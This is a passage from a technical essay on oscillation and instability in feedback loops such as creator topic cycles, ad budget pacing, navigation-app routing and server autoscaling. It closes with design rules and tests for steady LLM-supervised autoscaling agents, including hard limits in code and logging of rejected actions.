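If both creators make cooking videos, they share the audience equally. One can switch to travel and win viewers 1 and 3. The other's best response is music, which wins viewers 1 and 2. Cooking in turn beats music, so the creators keep changing topics even though the viewers' tastes stay the same.

The topics and numbers are invented, but the pattern comes from a proof in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018). The paper shows that a recommender can't always guarantee a stable outcome if it is fair to creators and always recommends something. Its definition of fairness includes giving equally suitable items the same chance of being recommended and the most suitable item the highest chance.

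Their remedy sometimes recommends nothing. If two videos suit a viewer to degrees of 0.9 and 0.5, the system shows the better one with probability 0.65, the other with probability 0.25, and neither with probability 0.10. Two creators with different topics then each expect 1.15 showings per three visits (one visit from each viewer), and neither gains by switching topics. However, the system recommends nothing on 23% of visits.

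Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that creators who keep making profitable changes under this rule always reach a stable outcome. Their model assumes that creators can switch freely among a fixed set of items. The proof uses no platform data, so it shows that creator cycles are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

### How delays and jumps disturb an advertising budget

An advertiser with $240 to spend in a day may want to spend about $10 an hour, but the price and number of available ad slots vary. Pacing software corrects for this with feedback. *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) describes a version that gives each part of the day its own budget. After each part, the software compares spending with the plan and adjusts the share of auctions in which the campaign bids. Other systems adjust the size of the bids instead.

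Advertisers who pay per click face an extra delay, because the click comes after the ad appears and the charge takes time to reach the controller. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) explains that spending then looks too low, so a controller that ignores the delay keeps raising its bids. When the charges arrive, the campaign may overspend or its spending may oscillate. The shop that kept reordering stock already on its way also failed to account for a delay.

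Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025), in *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*, tested several controllers in live auctions at Snap. Each controller multiplies a campaign's bids by a number between 0 and 1. The tests covered campaigns with small budgets and large audiences, where a small change in this multiplier changes spending a lot. The new controllers kept the multiplier fixed while spending was close to the plan, and otherwise changed it by a percentage that increased in steps with the error. The paper calls this hysteresis, but each change depends only on the present error, so in the terms used here it is a deadband with a variable gain.

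The table compares each version with Snap's existing controller.

| New controller | Pacing error | Variation in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard steps | +88% | +133% |
| Standard steps, spending averaged over 20 readings | +173% | +210% |
| Standard steps, multiplier averaged over 10 updates | +70% | −3% |
| Smaller steps, in steady operation | −13% | −54% |

With standard steps, the gain was too high and the multiplier entered a limit cycle. Averaging the spending readings made the oscillation worse because the readings in the average were nearly ten updates old. Averaging the multiplier reduced the oscillation, but the pacing error was still 70% higher than with the existing controller, although the paper describes spending as close to the ideal.

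Smaller steps improved both measures once spending was steady. During the build-up, the campaign spent far too little and took nearly half a day to reach its planned level. Apparaju and colleagues give no error figures for that phase, so the 13% improvement doesn't include it.

A small change in a bid can also cause a large jump in the number of auctions won. Suppose a rival bids $1.00 in 1,000 auctions every five minutes. Raising a constant bid from $0.99 to $1.01 takes a campaign from winning none of them to winning them all. If the campaign can afford only 500, no constant bid wins the right number, and its controller may alternate between buying everything and buying nothing.

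*Recurrent Neural Networks for Stochastic Control in Real-Time Bidding* (2020) describes a remedy that it credits to the engineer Niklas Karlsson. For each auction, the software picks a random bid from a range around the level the controller sets. Suppose 1,000 auctions each take a bid of about $1.00 to win. If the bids are spread evenly within 10 cents of the level, a level of $1.00 wins about half the auctions, and raising it by one cent wins about 50 more. Without the random spread, the same increase could win up to 1,000 more.

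In *Adaptive control using Heisenberg bidding*, Karlsson (2014) uses random variation in bids to change how strongly the advertising system responds to its controller. A wider range of bids makes the response gentler, but some bids will be higher than necessary and others too low to win a useful ad slot.

### Waiting for sales before changing the budget

Sales can take days to follow an ad. Karlsson's *Multivariable feedback control for multi-constraint optimization in online advertising* presents a controller for campaigns that must limit both their total spending and their spending per sale. An inner loop adjusts bids every few minutes to meet a daily budget, and an outer loop changes that budget once a day. Updating only once a day keeps the outer loop from reacting to the daily rise and fall in internet traffic.

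If the outer loop compared each day's spending with the same day's sales, it would misjudge the effect of every budget change. In Karlsson's simulated campaign, 40% of the sales that an ad brings appear at the first daily reading and the rest over the following days. If a campaign exactly at its cost limit had its budget raised from $500 to $700, and the extra ads were just as effective, the first reading would show only enough sales to justify spending $580. The campaign would appear to be overspending by $120, and the controller would cut the budget unnecessarily.

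To prevent this, Karlsson delays the spending figure in the same way as the sales before comparing them. Both then correspond to $580, and the error is zero. Karlsson proves that the loop is stable under certain conditions, assuming that the inner loop spends each daily budget exactly and that the cost per sale rises with the budget. The test used artificial data and gave the controller the true delay, which a real controller could only estimate.

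Karlsson also sets a small minimum budget. A budget of zero would produce no spending and no sales, so the controller would measure no error and keep the budget at zero. The design also avoids adjusting bids through a separate multiplier for each limit. Raising one multiplier can either raise or lower the bids, depending on the value of the other, so a change meant to correct an error could amplify it.

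### Drivers sent to the same free road

Gaode Map, a navigation app, had 730 million monthly users in China in 2022, according to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023). When an app sends many drivers to the same clear road, they can congest it.

Suppose 1,000 app users reach a fork between two identical roads every 15 minutes, and every 100 cars on a road add two minutes to the journey. If the app sends everyone down the road that was faster for the previous group, all 1,000 take one road, and the next 1,000 take the other. This adds 20 minutes to every journey, whereas an even split would add 10.

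The app could instead send each driver down the first road with probability *p*. After each group, it could lower *p* by one percentage point for every minute that road was slower than the other, and raise it at the same rate if the road was faster. Starting at 100%, *p* would fall to 80%, 68% and 61%, and approach 50%. Randomised advice lets the app shift traffic gradually, as randomised bids allow gradual shifts in an auction, but the app still needs a moderate gain. If it changed *p* by more than five points per minute of difference, the swings would grow again.

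*Reducing urban traffic congestion due to localized routing decisions* (2020) models this kind of advice, using probabilities to divide drivers among the roads leaving each junction. Spreading out trades that would otherwise happen together likewise reduced extreme selling in the simulated markets described earlier.

Old information is not the only cause of such swings. In Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, drivers have current information and change their habits gradually. Two roads are so congested that cars leave each of them at the same fixed rate. If *A* cars arrive per unit of time, *r* is the share that take the first road, and *z* is the number of cars on the second road minus the number on the first, then

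d*z*/d*t* = *A*·(1 − 2*r*)

d*r*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *r*)·*z*

While the first of two roads has fewer cars, a growing share of drivers choose it. When the roads become equally full, most new arrivals are still taking the first road, so it becomes the fuller one. The share then starts to fall, and the same overshoot happens in the other direction. These swings never die out when the roads are congested, but they do when the roads are uncongested, because a fuller road then also lets more cars out.

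Slowing every driver's reaction by the same factor doesn't damp the oscillation. By these equations, halving the reaction speed only makes each small swing take about 40% longer. Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose varying the reaction speed with congestion, so that drivers react faster the further travel times rise above their equilibrium values, and not at all when travel times are below them.

The remedy ended the swings in a simulation of seven roads with unlimited capacity. But the proof that it works requires the flow out of a road to rise with the travel time, which is impossible once the road is at capacity, so the proof doesn't cover the two congested roads that produced the swings. The app would also have to know the equilibrium travel times.

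Bianchin and Pasqualetti compare the model with sensor data from two parallel freeways in Southern California on Friday, 6 March 2020, and find it consistent with the recorded traffic. However, the sensors counted cars, and the share of drivers choosing each freeway came from the model. One day of such data can't show that apps caused the changes in traffic.

LLMs have been used in this field mainly as simulated travellers. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, compared two methods of simulating day-to-day route choice. In the first, LLMs made the whole decision, and traffic remained unstable. In the second, one LLM represented each group of similar travellers and only judged which routes had gone well. A fixed rule then raised the probability of choosing those routes, in steps that shrank over time. With this second method,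 traffic on three road networks settled close to the point where no traveller could save time by switching routes.

Shrinking steps would make almost any process settle eventually, so closeness to that point is better evidence than steadiness. The small steps could also make the travellers slow to respond if a road closed late in the simulation.

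## Designing and testing an agent for steady control

Engineers can guard against many of these faults before an agent goes live. Autoscaling, which adds and removes servers as traffic changes, is a good example because it combines delay, noise and coarse actions.

Suppose a website receives 1,200 requests a second. Each server can handle 100 a second, but the operator plans for 60 to leave room for sudden increases, so the site needs 20 servers. An agent decides once a minute how many to run. A new server takes three minutes to start, but a running one can stop immediately. These numbers are invented.

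### Measure the delay and count the servers that are starting

Start-up time is only part of the delay. A one-minute average lags traffic by about half a minute, and an LLM may take another half minute to answer. The designer should time the whole path, from a change in traffic to the first request that a new server handles.

In the table below, traffic jumps to 1,800 requests a second just before minute 0, so the site needs 30 servers. One agent counts only running servers, while the other also counts those that are starting.

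| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, starting servers ignored | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Change ordered | +10 | +10 | +10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Running, starting servers counted | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Change ordered | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent orders the same ten servers three times, then has to stop 20.

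To count the servers that are still starting, the control software should check which ones have reported that they are ready, instead of assuming that each takes three minutes. It should also stop counting a server that hasn't reported within a time limit, such as 15 minutes. Otherwise one failed start would leave the site a server short indefinitely.

An LLM needs the same list in its prompt, along with its recent actions. ORACL, an LLM autoscaler (Bai, Islam and colleagues, 2026), also includes each service's startup time in the prompt so that the model can scale up slow-starting services earlier. Its prompts replace many numbers with labels such as "low", "medium" and "high", because language models can miss small differences between readings. Labels hide some noise, but a reading near a boundary can flip between two labels, so the boundaries need hysteresis too.

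### Choose a reading that follows the load

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Chaos*, describe HeteroScale, which scales LLM services on tens of thousands of processors at ByteDance. They replayed eight hours of recorded traffic in a test environment and had the system scale based on one metric at a time.

When HeteroScale used the wait for the first token to decide how many servers to run, it added too many and then corrected repeatedly. Waiting times barely change until the servers are nearly full, then rise sharply, so the loop's effective gain depends on how busy the system is. Processor use during text generation stayed high even when traffic fell, so it didn't indicate when to remove servers. The number of tokens generated per second followed traffic well, and ByteDance adopted it as the main metric for scaling.

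For the website, the rate of incoming requests is a better reading than processor use, because processor use can't exceed 100%. If traffic rose to 6,000 requests a second, the processors on 20 servers would be full, and an estimate based on processor use would be 34 servers, when the site would need 100.

### Set thresholds, steps and timing

Dividing the request rate by 60 gives the number of servers needed. The fleet includes both running servers and those still starting. Suppose random variation in traffic has a standard deviation of 4%, or 0.8 servers when the site needs 20. An agent that set the fleet to its latest estimate, rounded to the nearest server, would change the fleet in about 960 of the 1,440 minutes in a day. The following settings prevent this.

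| | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Act when | the need is over 12% above the fleet | the highest need in the past ten minutes is over 20% below the fleet |
| Largest change per minute | half of the fleet | a tenth of the fleet |

When a threshold is crossed, the agent moves the fleet towards the number needed, rounded up.

The 12% threshold is three standard deviations of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from minute to minute, it crosses this threshold about twice a day with 20 servers. The first false alarm typically raises the fleet to 23, and noise then almost never reaches the new threshold. But the three extra servers keep running until traffic changes.

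The threshold for removal is further away because a needless server only costs money, whereas a wrongly removed one takes three minutes to replace.

The ten-minute window also sets a minimum time between an addition and a removal, because the high reading that triggered the addition stays in the window for ten minutes. The agent can still add servers straight after removing some, but it can't complete more than six cycles an hour. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, has a similar feature called a stabilisation window. Before removing copies of a program, its autoscaler uses the highest number of copies it calculated during the window.

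HeteroScale also combines separate thresholds, minimum times between changes and damped steps. A backup rule based on waiting times adds 20% more servers when the delay is severe and 10% when it is moderate, but removes only 5% at a time. Li and colleagues report that autoscaling cut the number of processors one service occupied by 41%. They don't publish the minimum times or count reversals, so the deployment shows that these safeguards are practical at scale but not how much each one contributes.

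### Let the LLM adjust the target slowly

Ordinary code can apply all these rules in milliseconds. An LLM is more useful as a slow supervisor that adjusts the target. For example, it could read a sales calendar and lower the target from 60 to 55 requests per server before a busy evening.

Du and Chan rank the roles of an LLM by how closely it is tied to the fast loop. It can interpret information, supervise a controller, plan tasks or issue the control actions itself. Engineers can give weaker guarantees as the LLM is tied more closely to the loop. Du and Chan favour supervision for systems in use today, with a check on every new setting before it reaches the coded controller. Calls to the LLM must be at least as far apart as the time it takes to compute a response, and the software can make fewer calls by waiting until conditions have changed enough since the last one.

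For the website, the software could call the LLM every 15 minutes, or sooner if traffic has changed by 25%. The software would accept only targets between 50 and 70, and changes of at most 5 per call. Moving the target from 60 to 55 raises the calculated need by 9%, which is within the 12% band, so one odd answer would not start any servers if the fleet already matched the need.

When a call fails, the coded controller keeps the last target and continues to scale. After an hour without a valid answer, it returns the target to 60. The time limit matters because the last accepted target may itself be wrong, as it was when Rosenthal's safety gate held a distillation column at a bad setting. ORACL has no such inner loop, and Bai and colleagues report that the model sometimes ran over its allotted time, which briefly stalled scaling.

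The supervisor doesn't have to be an LLM. In *MAS-H²* (Hamzeh and Vahdatian, 2026), a coded top layer chooses between saving money and improving performance. Lower layers then forecast demand and change the number of servers, always in the same order so they don't interfere with each other.

### Why limits belong in code

Models don't reliably follow limits written into their prompts. In *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Kara, Mate and colleagues had LLMs with 8 to 12 billion parameters manage a simulated sensor network and a simulated computer network infected with malware. The prompts included the constraints, and a validator in code rejected any action that broke them.

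The validator never rejected an action from hand-written rules, but it rejected between 5.6% and 90% of the LLMs' proposals, depending on the model and task. In the sensor network, one model's rejected proposals were all attempts to raise transmission power already at its maximum. In the malware task, the validator rejected 43.5% of Qwen3.5-9B's proposals when the model received a new prompt at every step, and 90% when it worked as an agent with tools. Kara and colleagues suspect that the agent's growing record of earlier steps drew the model's attention away from the limits.

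A limit in code applies whatever the model writes, and engineers can test it separately and keep it when they replace the model. A limit in the prompt works only if the model applies it correctly on every call. Larger models would probably break fewer limits, but a model that is already making mistakes may get the limit wrong too. Training can make an agent smoother, as the penalties for robot controllers did, but it doesn't guarantee that each step stays within a maximum size.

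The thresholds, step sizes, minimum times, fleet limits, failure rules and any budget cap belong in code. The prompt should contain the goals, the start-up time, recent actions and the servers now starting. It should also state the limits, so that the model proposes fewer actions that the code will reject.

A validator can also hide the fact that an agent is useless. The tool-using agents in the malware task carried out only 0.1 to 0.2 actions per step because the validator blocked nearly all the others they proposed. Operators should log rejected actions as well as executed ones.

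### Five measures of steadiness

Let *N*(*t*) be the size of the fleet after the decision at minute *t*, including servers that are starting.

- Switch count is the number of minutes in which *N*(*t*) differs from *N*(*t*−1).
- The sum of absolute changes is Σ|*N*(*t*) − *N*(*t*−1)|.
- Overshoot is how far the number of running servers goes past its final value, as a share of the change needed.
- Settling time is how long the number of running servers takes to come within one of its final value and stay there.
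- Run-to-run variance is here the variance of *N*(*t*) across repeated runs, averaged over all minutes.

The first four measures give the following results for the jump from 20 to 30 servers.

| | Starting servers ignored | Starting servers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Switch count | 5 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 50 | 10 |
| Overshoot | 100% | 0% |
| Settling time | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

The first two measures also rise when traffic changes. If the need goes from 20 to 40 servers and back during a day, the changes made by an agent that follows it exactly add up to 40, so only a sum above 40 suggests a fault. Counting reversals also helps, because a steady rise in traffic causes many switches but no reversals.

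### Steadiness in autoscaling experiments

In *Learning to Remember*, Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026) trained an RL agent to supervise the standard Kubernetes autoscaler. Once a minute, the agent chose one of four targets for processor use, and the autoscaler then set the number of copies of a program. The agent could also double or triple the recorded traffic. The table shows single runs of 1,000 minutes on one cluster. KEDA is a rule-based autoscaler, set to keep a fixed request rate per copy.

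| Autoscaler | Traffic | Sum of absolute changes | Average copies | Average response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, fixed 50% target | As recorded | 97 | 1.5 | 58.8 |
| RL agent | As recorded | 611 | 8.9 | 27.0 |
| RL agent | Amplified | 1,368 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| KEDA | Amplified | 2,325 | 47.8 | 21.6 |

Autoscalers that made few changes still gave poor service. With the fixed Kubernetes target, average response time stayed within the 50-millisecond limit in only 43.5% of minutes. A simpler RL agent changed the number of copies even less, by an average of 52 per run, and met the limit about half the time. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that low activity alone does not prove stability. They attribute the Kubernetes autoscaler's slow response partly to its waiting period, but the 30-second window they describe applies only to removing copies.

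They also report that the main RL agent made 59% fewer changes than KEDA and used 75% fewer copies. But these figures compare the agent's average over five traffic samples with KEDA's result on one. On that sample, the agent made 35% fewer changes on one cluster and 41% fewer on the other, and used about half as many copies.

The agent chose the lowest target, 30%, most of the time. A Kubernetes autoscaler with a fixed 30% target would therefore have been the most informative simple-rule baseline, but the experiment didn't include one.

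Reinforcement learning (RL) alone was less steady than a simple rule in a simulation reported in Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026), *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*. The rule, which added servers above 70% processor use and removed them below 40%, changed the number of servers 3,139 times. Two RL methods changed it 3,298 and 3,785 times. A third RL method, combined with code that applied only 60% of each calculated change, made 2,488 changes.

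That is 21% fewer changes than the rule made, or 16% fewer in a second comparison, where the rule made 2,974 changes. Kumar and colleagues didn't try the limiter with the rule, so the limiter's benefit may not depend on RL. The results they report for the third method without the limiter are identical to those for a different RL method, which makes the limiter's own effect hard to judge. The simulated servers also started without delay, so the experiment left out a main cause of overreaction.

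There is less evidence on LLM autoscalers. Bai and colleagues compared one, ORACL, with a threshold rule and two learned autoscalers on a small online shop. When the learned autoscalers had only a day of training data, ORACL's average response time was 162 milliseconds, compared with 206 to 269 for the others. On a larger application, where the learned autoscalers were fully trained, the best of them was about 10% faster than ORACL. The paper doesn't report how often any of the autoscalers changed the number of servers.

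### Seven tests for the website's agent

Each test runs the agent in a simulator, where its decisions change the number of servers and the next reading. Every test starts with 20 servers unless the table gives a different starting traffic level.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Constant traffic with noise | Hold traffic at 1,200 requests a second with 4% noise for 24 hours | At most one addition and no removals |
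| Step change | Raise traffic from 1,200 to 1,800 at once | One order of ten servers, no overshoot, settled within four minutes |
| Traffic at a threshold | Hold traffic at 1,344 for two hours, then repeat from the start at 960, both with noise | At most one change in each run |
| Longer delay | Repeat the step with start-up times of 6 and 12 minutes | The same single order and no overshoot |
| Slow sweep | Raise traffic from 600 to 2,400 over four hours, then lower it at the same speed | At equal traffic, the fleet on the way down is at most 1.4 times the fleet on the way up, plus two servers |
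| Repeated runs | Send the LLM one prompt 30 times, then run the whole loop 30 times from one saved state | Targets differ by at most 5, and every run passes the other tests |
| Several agents | Let two agents manage the same fleet during the step | Together they order ten servers |

The settings determine the pass criteria. For example, 1,344 requests a second require 22.4 servers, exactly 12% more than 20. At that load, an agent with a single threshold at 12% would keep adding and removing a server, while the agent designed here should add a few and stop.

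Testing with the longer delay shows whether the agent has learned or assumed a fixed start-up time. An agent that stopped counting the new servers after three minutes would order ten more while the first ten were still starting.

The factor of 1.4 in the sweep is the ratio of the two thresholds (1.12/0.80), and the two extra servers allow for the ten-minute window. A gap wider than these two allowances explain would be sticking. Repeating the sweep at half speed separates hysteresis from delay, because it shrinks the part of the gap caused by delay but not the part caused by the thresholds.

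Repeating the prompts measures randomness in the model's answers, and repeating runs of the whole loop shows how much feedback amplifies it. The limit of 5 on the targets matches the change that the deadband can absorb.

Two agents that both detect a shortage of ten servers may each order ten, leaving a surplus of ten. One remedy is to give a single controller responsibility for the fleet. HeteroScale similarly scales the servers that read prompts and those that write answers from one measurement, so that their ratio stays the same. ORACL lets several LLM agents make proposals and chooses the larger allocation when they conflict. This protects the service but tends to make the fleet too large. If the agents' errors are independent and normally distributed, the larger of two proposals is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the largest of four is 1.03.

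The tester should also run the coded rules alone, with a fixed target of 60, as the simple-rule baseline.

### Why replaying a log can't replace these tests

A replay leaves the loop open, as the hotel controller's shadow running did. Suppose the old controller handled the jump in traffic correctly, so the log shows 20 running servers at minutes 0, 1 and 2, and 30 from minute 3. A tester feeds these readings to the agent that ignores servers that are still starting.

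The agent recommends ten more servers at minutes 0, 1 and 2, then no change. Each recommendation matches the shortage in the log at that moment, so the agent would score well if graded minute by minute. But nobody carried out the recommendations, so the log doesn't show the surplus servers they would have added or the removals that would have followed.

A tester can still use recorded traffic if the simulator calculates the number of servers from the agent's own decisions. Shaikh and colleagues did this with recorded requests on real clusters, as did Li and colleagues when they compared readings. The method assumes that the servers don't affect the traffic, which is only roughly true because users may reload a slow page and add requests when the site is already overloaded. A simulator can account for these reloads by resending some failed requests.

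### Do the safeguards slow the response to an emergency?

Capping how many servers the agent can order at once can prolong an overload, but in the worked case the start-up time usually matters more. Suppose traffic doubles to 2,400 requests a second. The 20 running servers can handle only 2,000, and no new server is ready until minute 3. The cap limits the first order to ten servers, but the resulting 30 can handle the traffic, so the overload lasts three minutes with or without the cap.

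After a fivefold jump to 6,000, however, the site needs at least 60 servers. Without the cap, they would be ready at minute 3. With it, the site has 45 at minute 4 and 67 at minute 5, so the cap adds two minutes of overload. An exception could lift the cap after two successive readings of more than twice the fleet's size. All the servers would then be ready at minute 4, and a single faulty reading still couldn't trigger an order for 80 servers.

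Most of the other safeguards restrict only removals. The LLM doesn't slow the response either, because the coded controller never waits for it. By contrast, the tool-using agents in Kara and colleagues' experiments made every decision themselves and had median decision times of 11 to 45 seconds, while the hand-written rules took about 2 milliseconds.

Making server removals reversible helps when traffic returns suddenly. Before removing a server, HeteroScale stops sending it requests but keeps it running while monitoring response times. If they get worse, HeteroScale immediately starts sending it requests again, without another start-up. This requires some extra running time. For one service, ByteDance also keeps a high minimum number of servers to be ready for surges.

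Some emergencies require fast removal instead, such as when a faulty program floods the site with requests and runs up a large bill. The limit of a tenth of the fleet per minute would make removal too slow, so operators need a manual control that overrides it.
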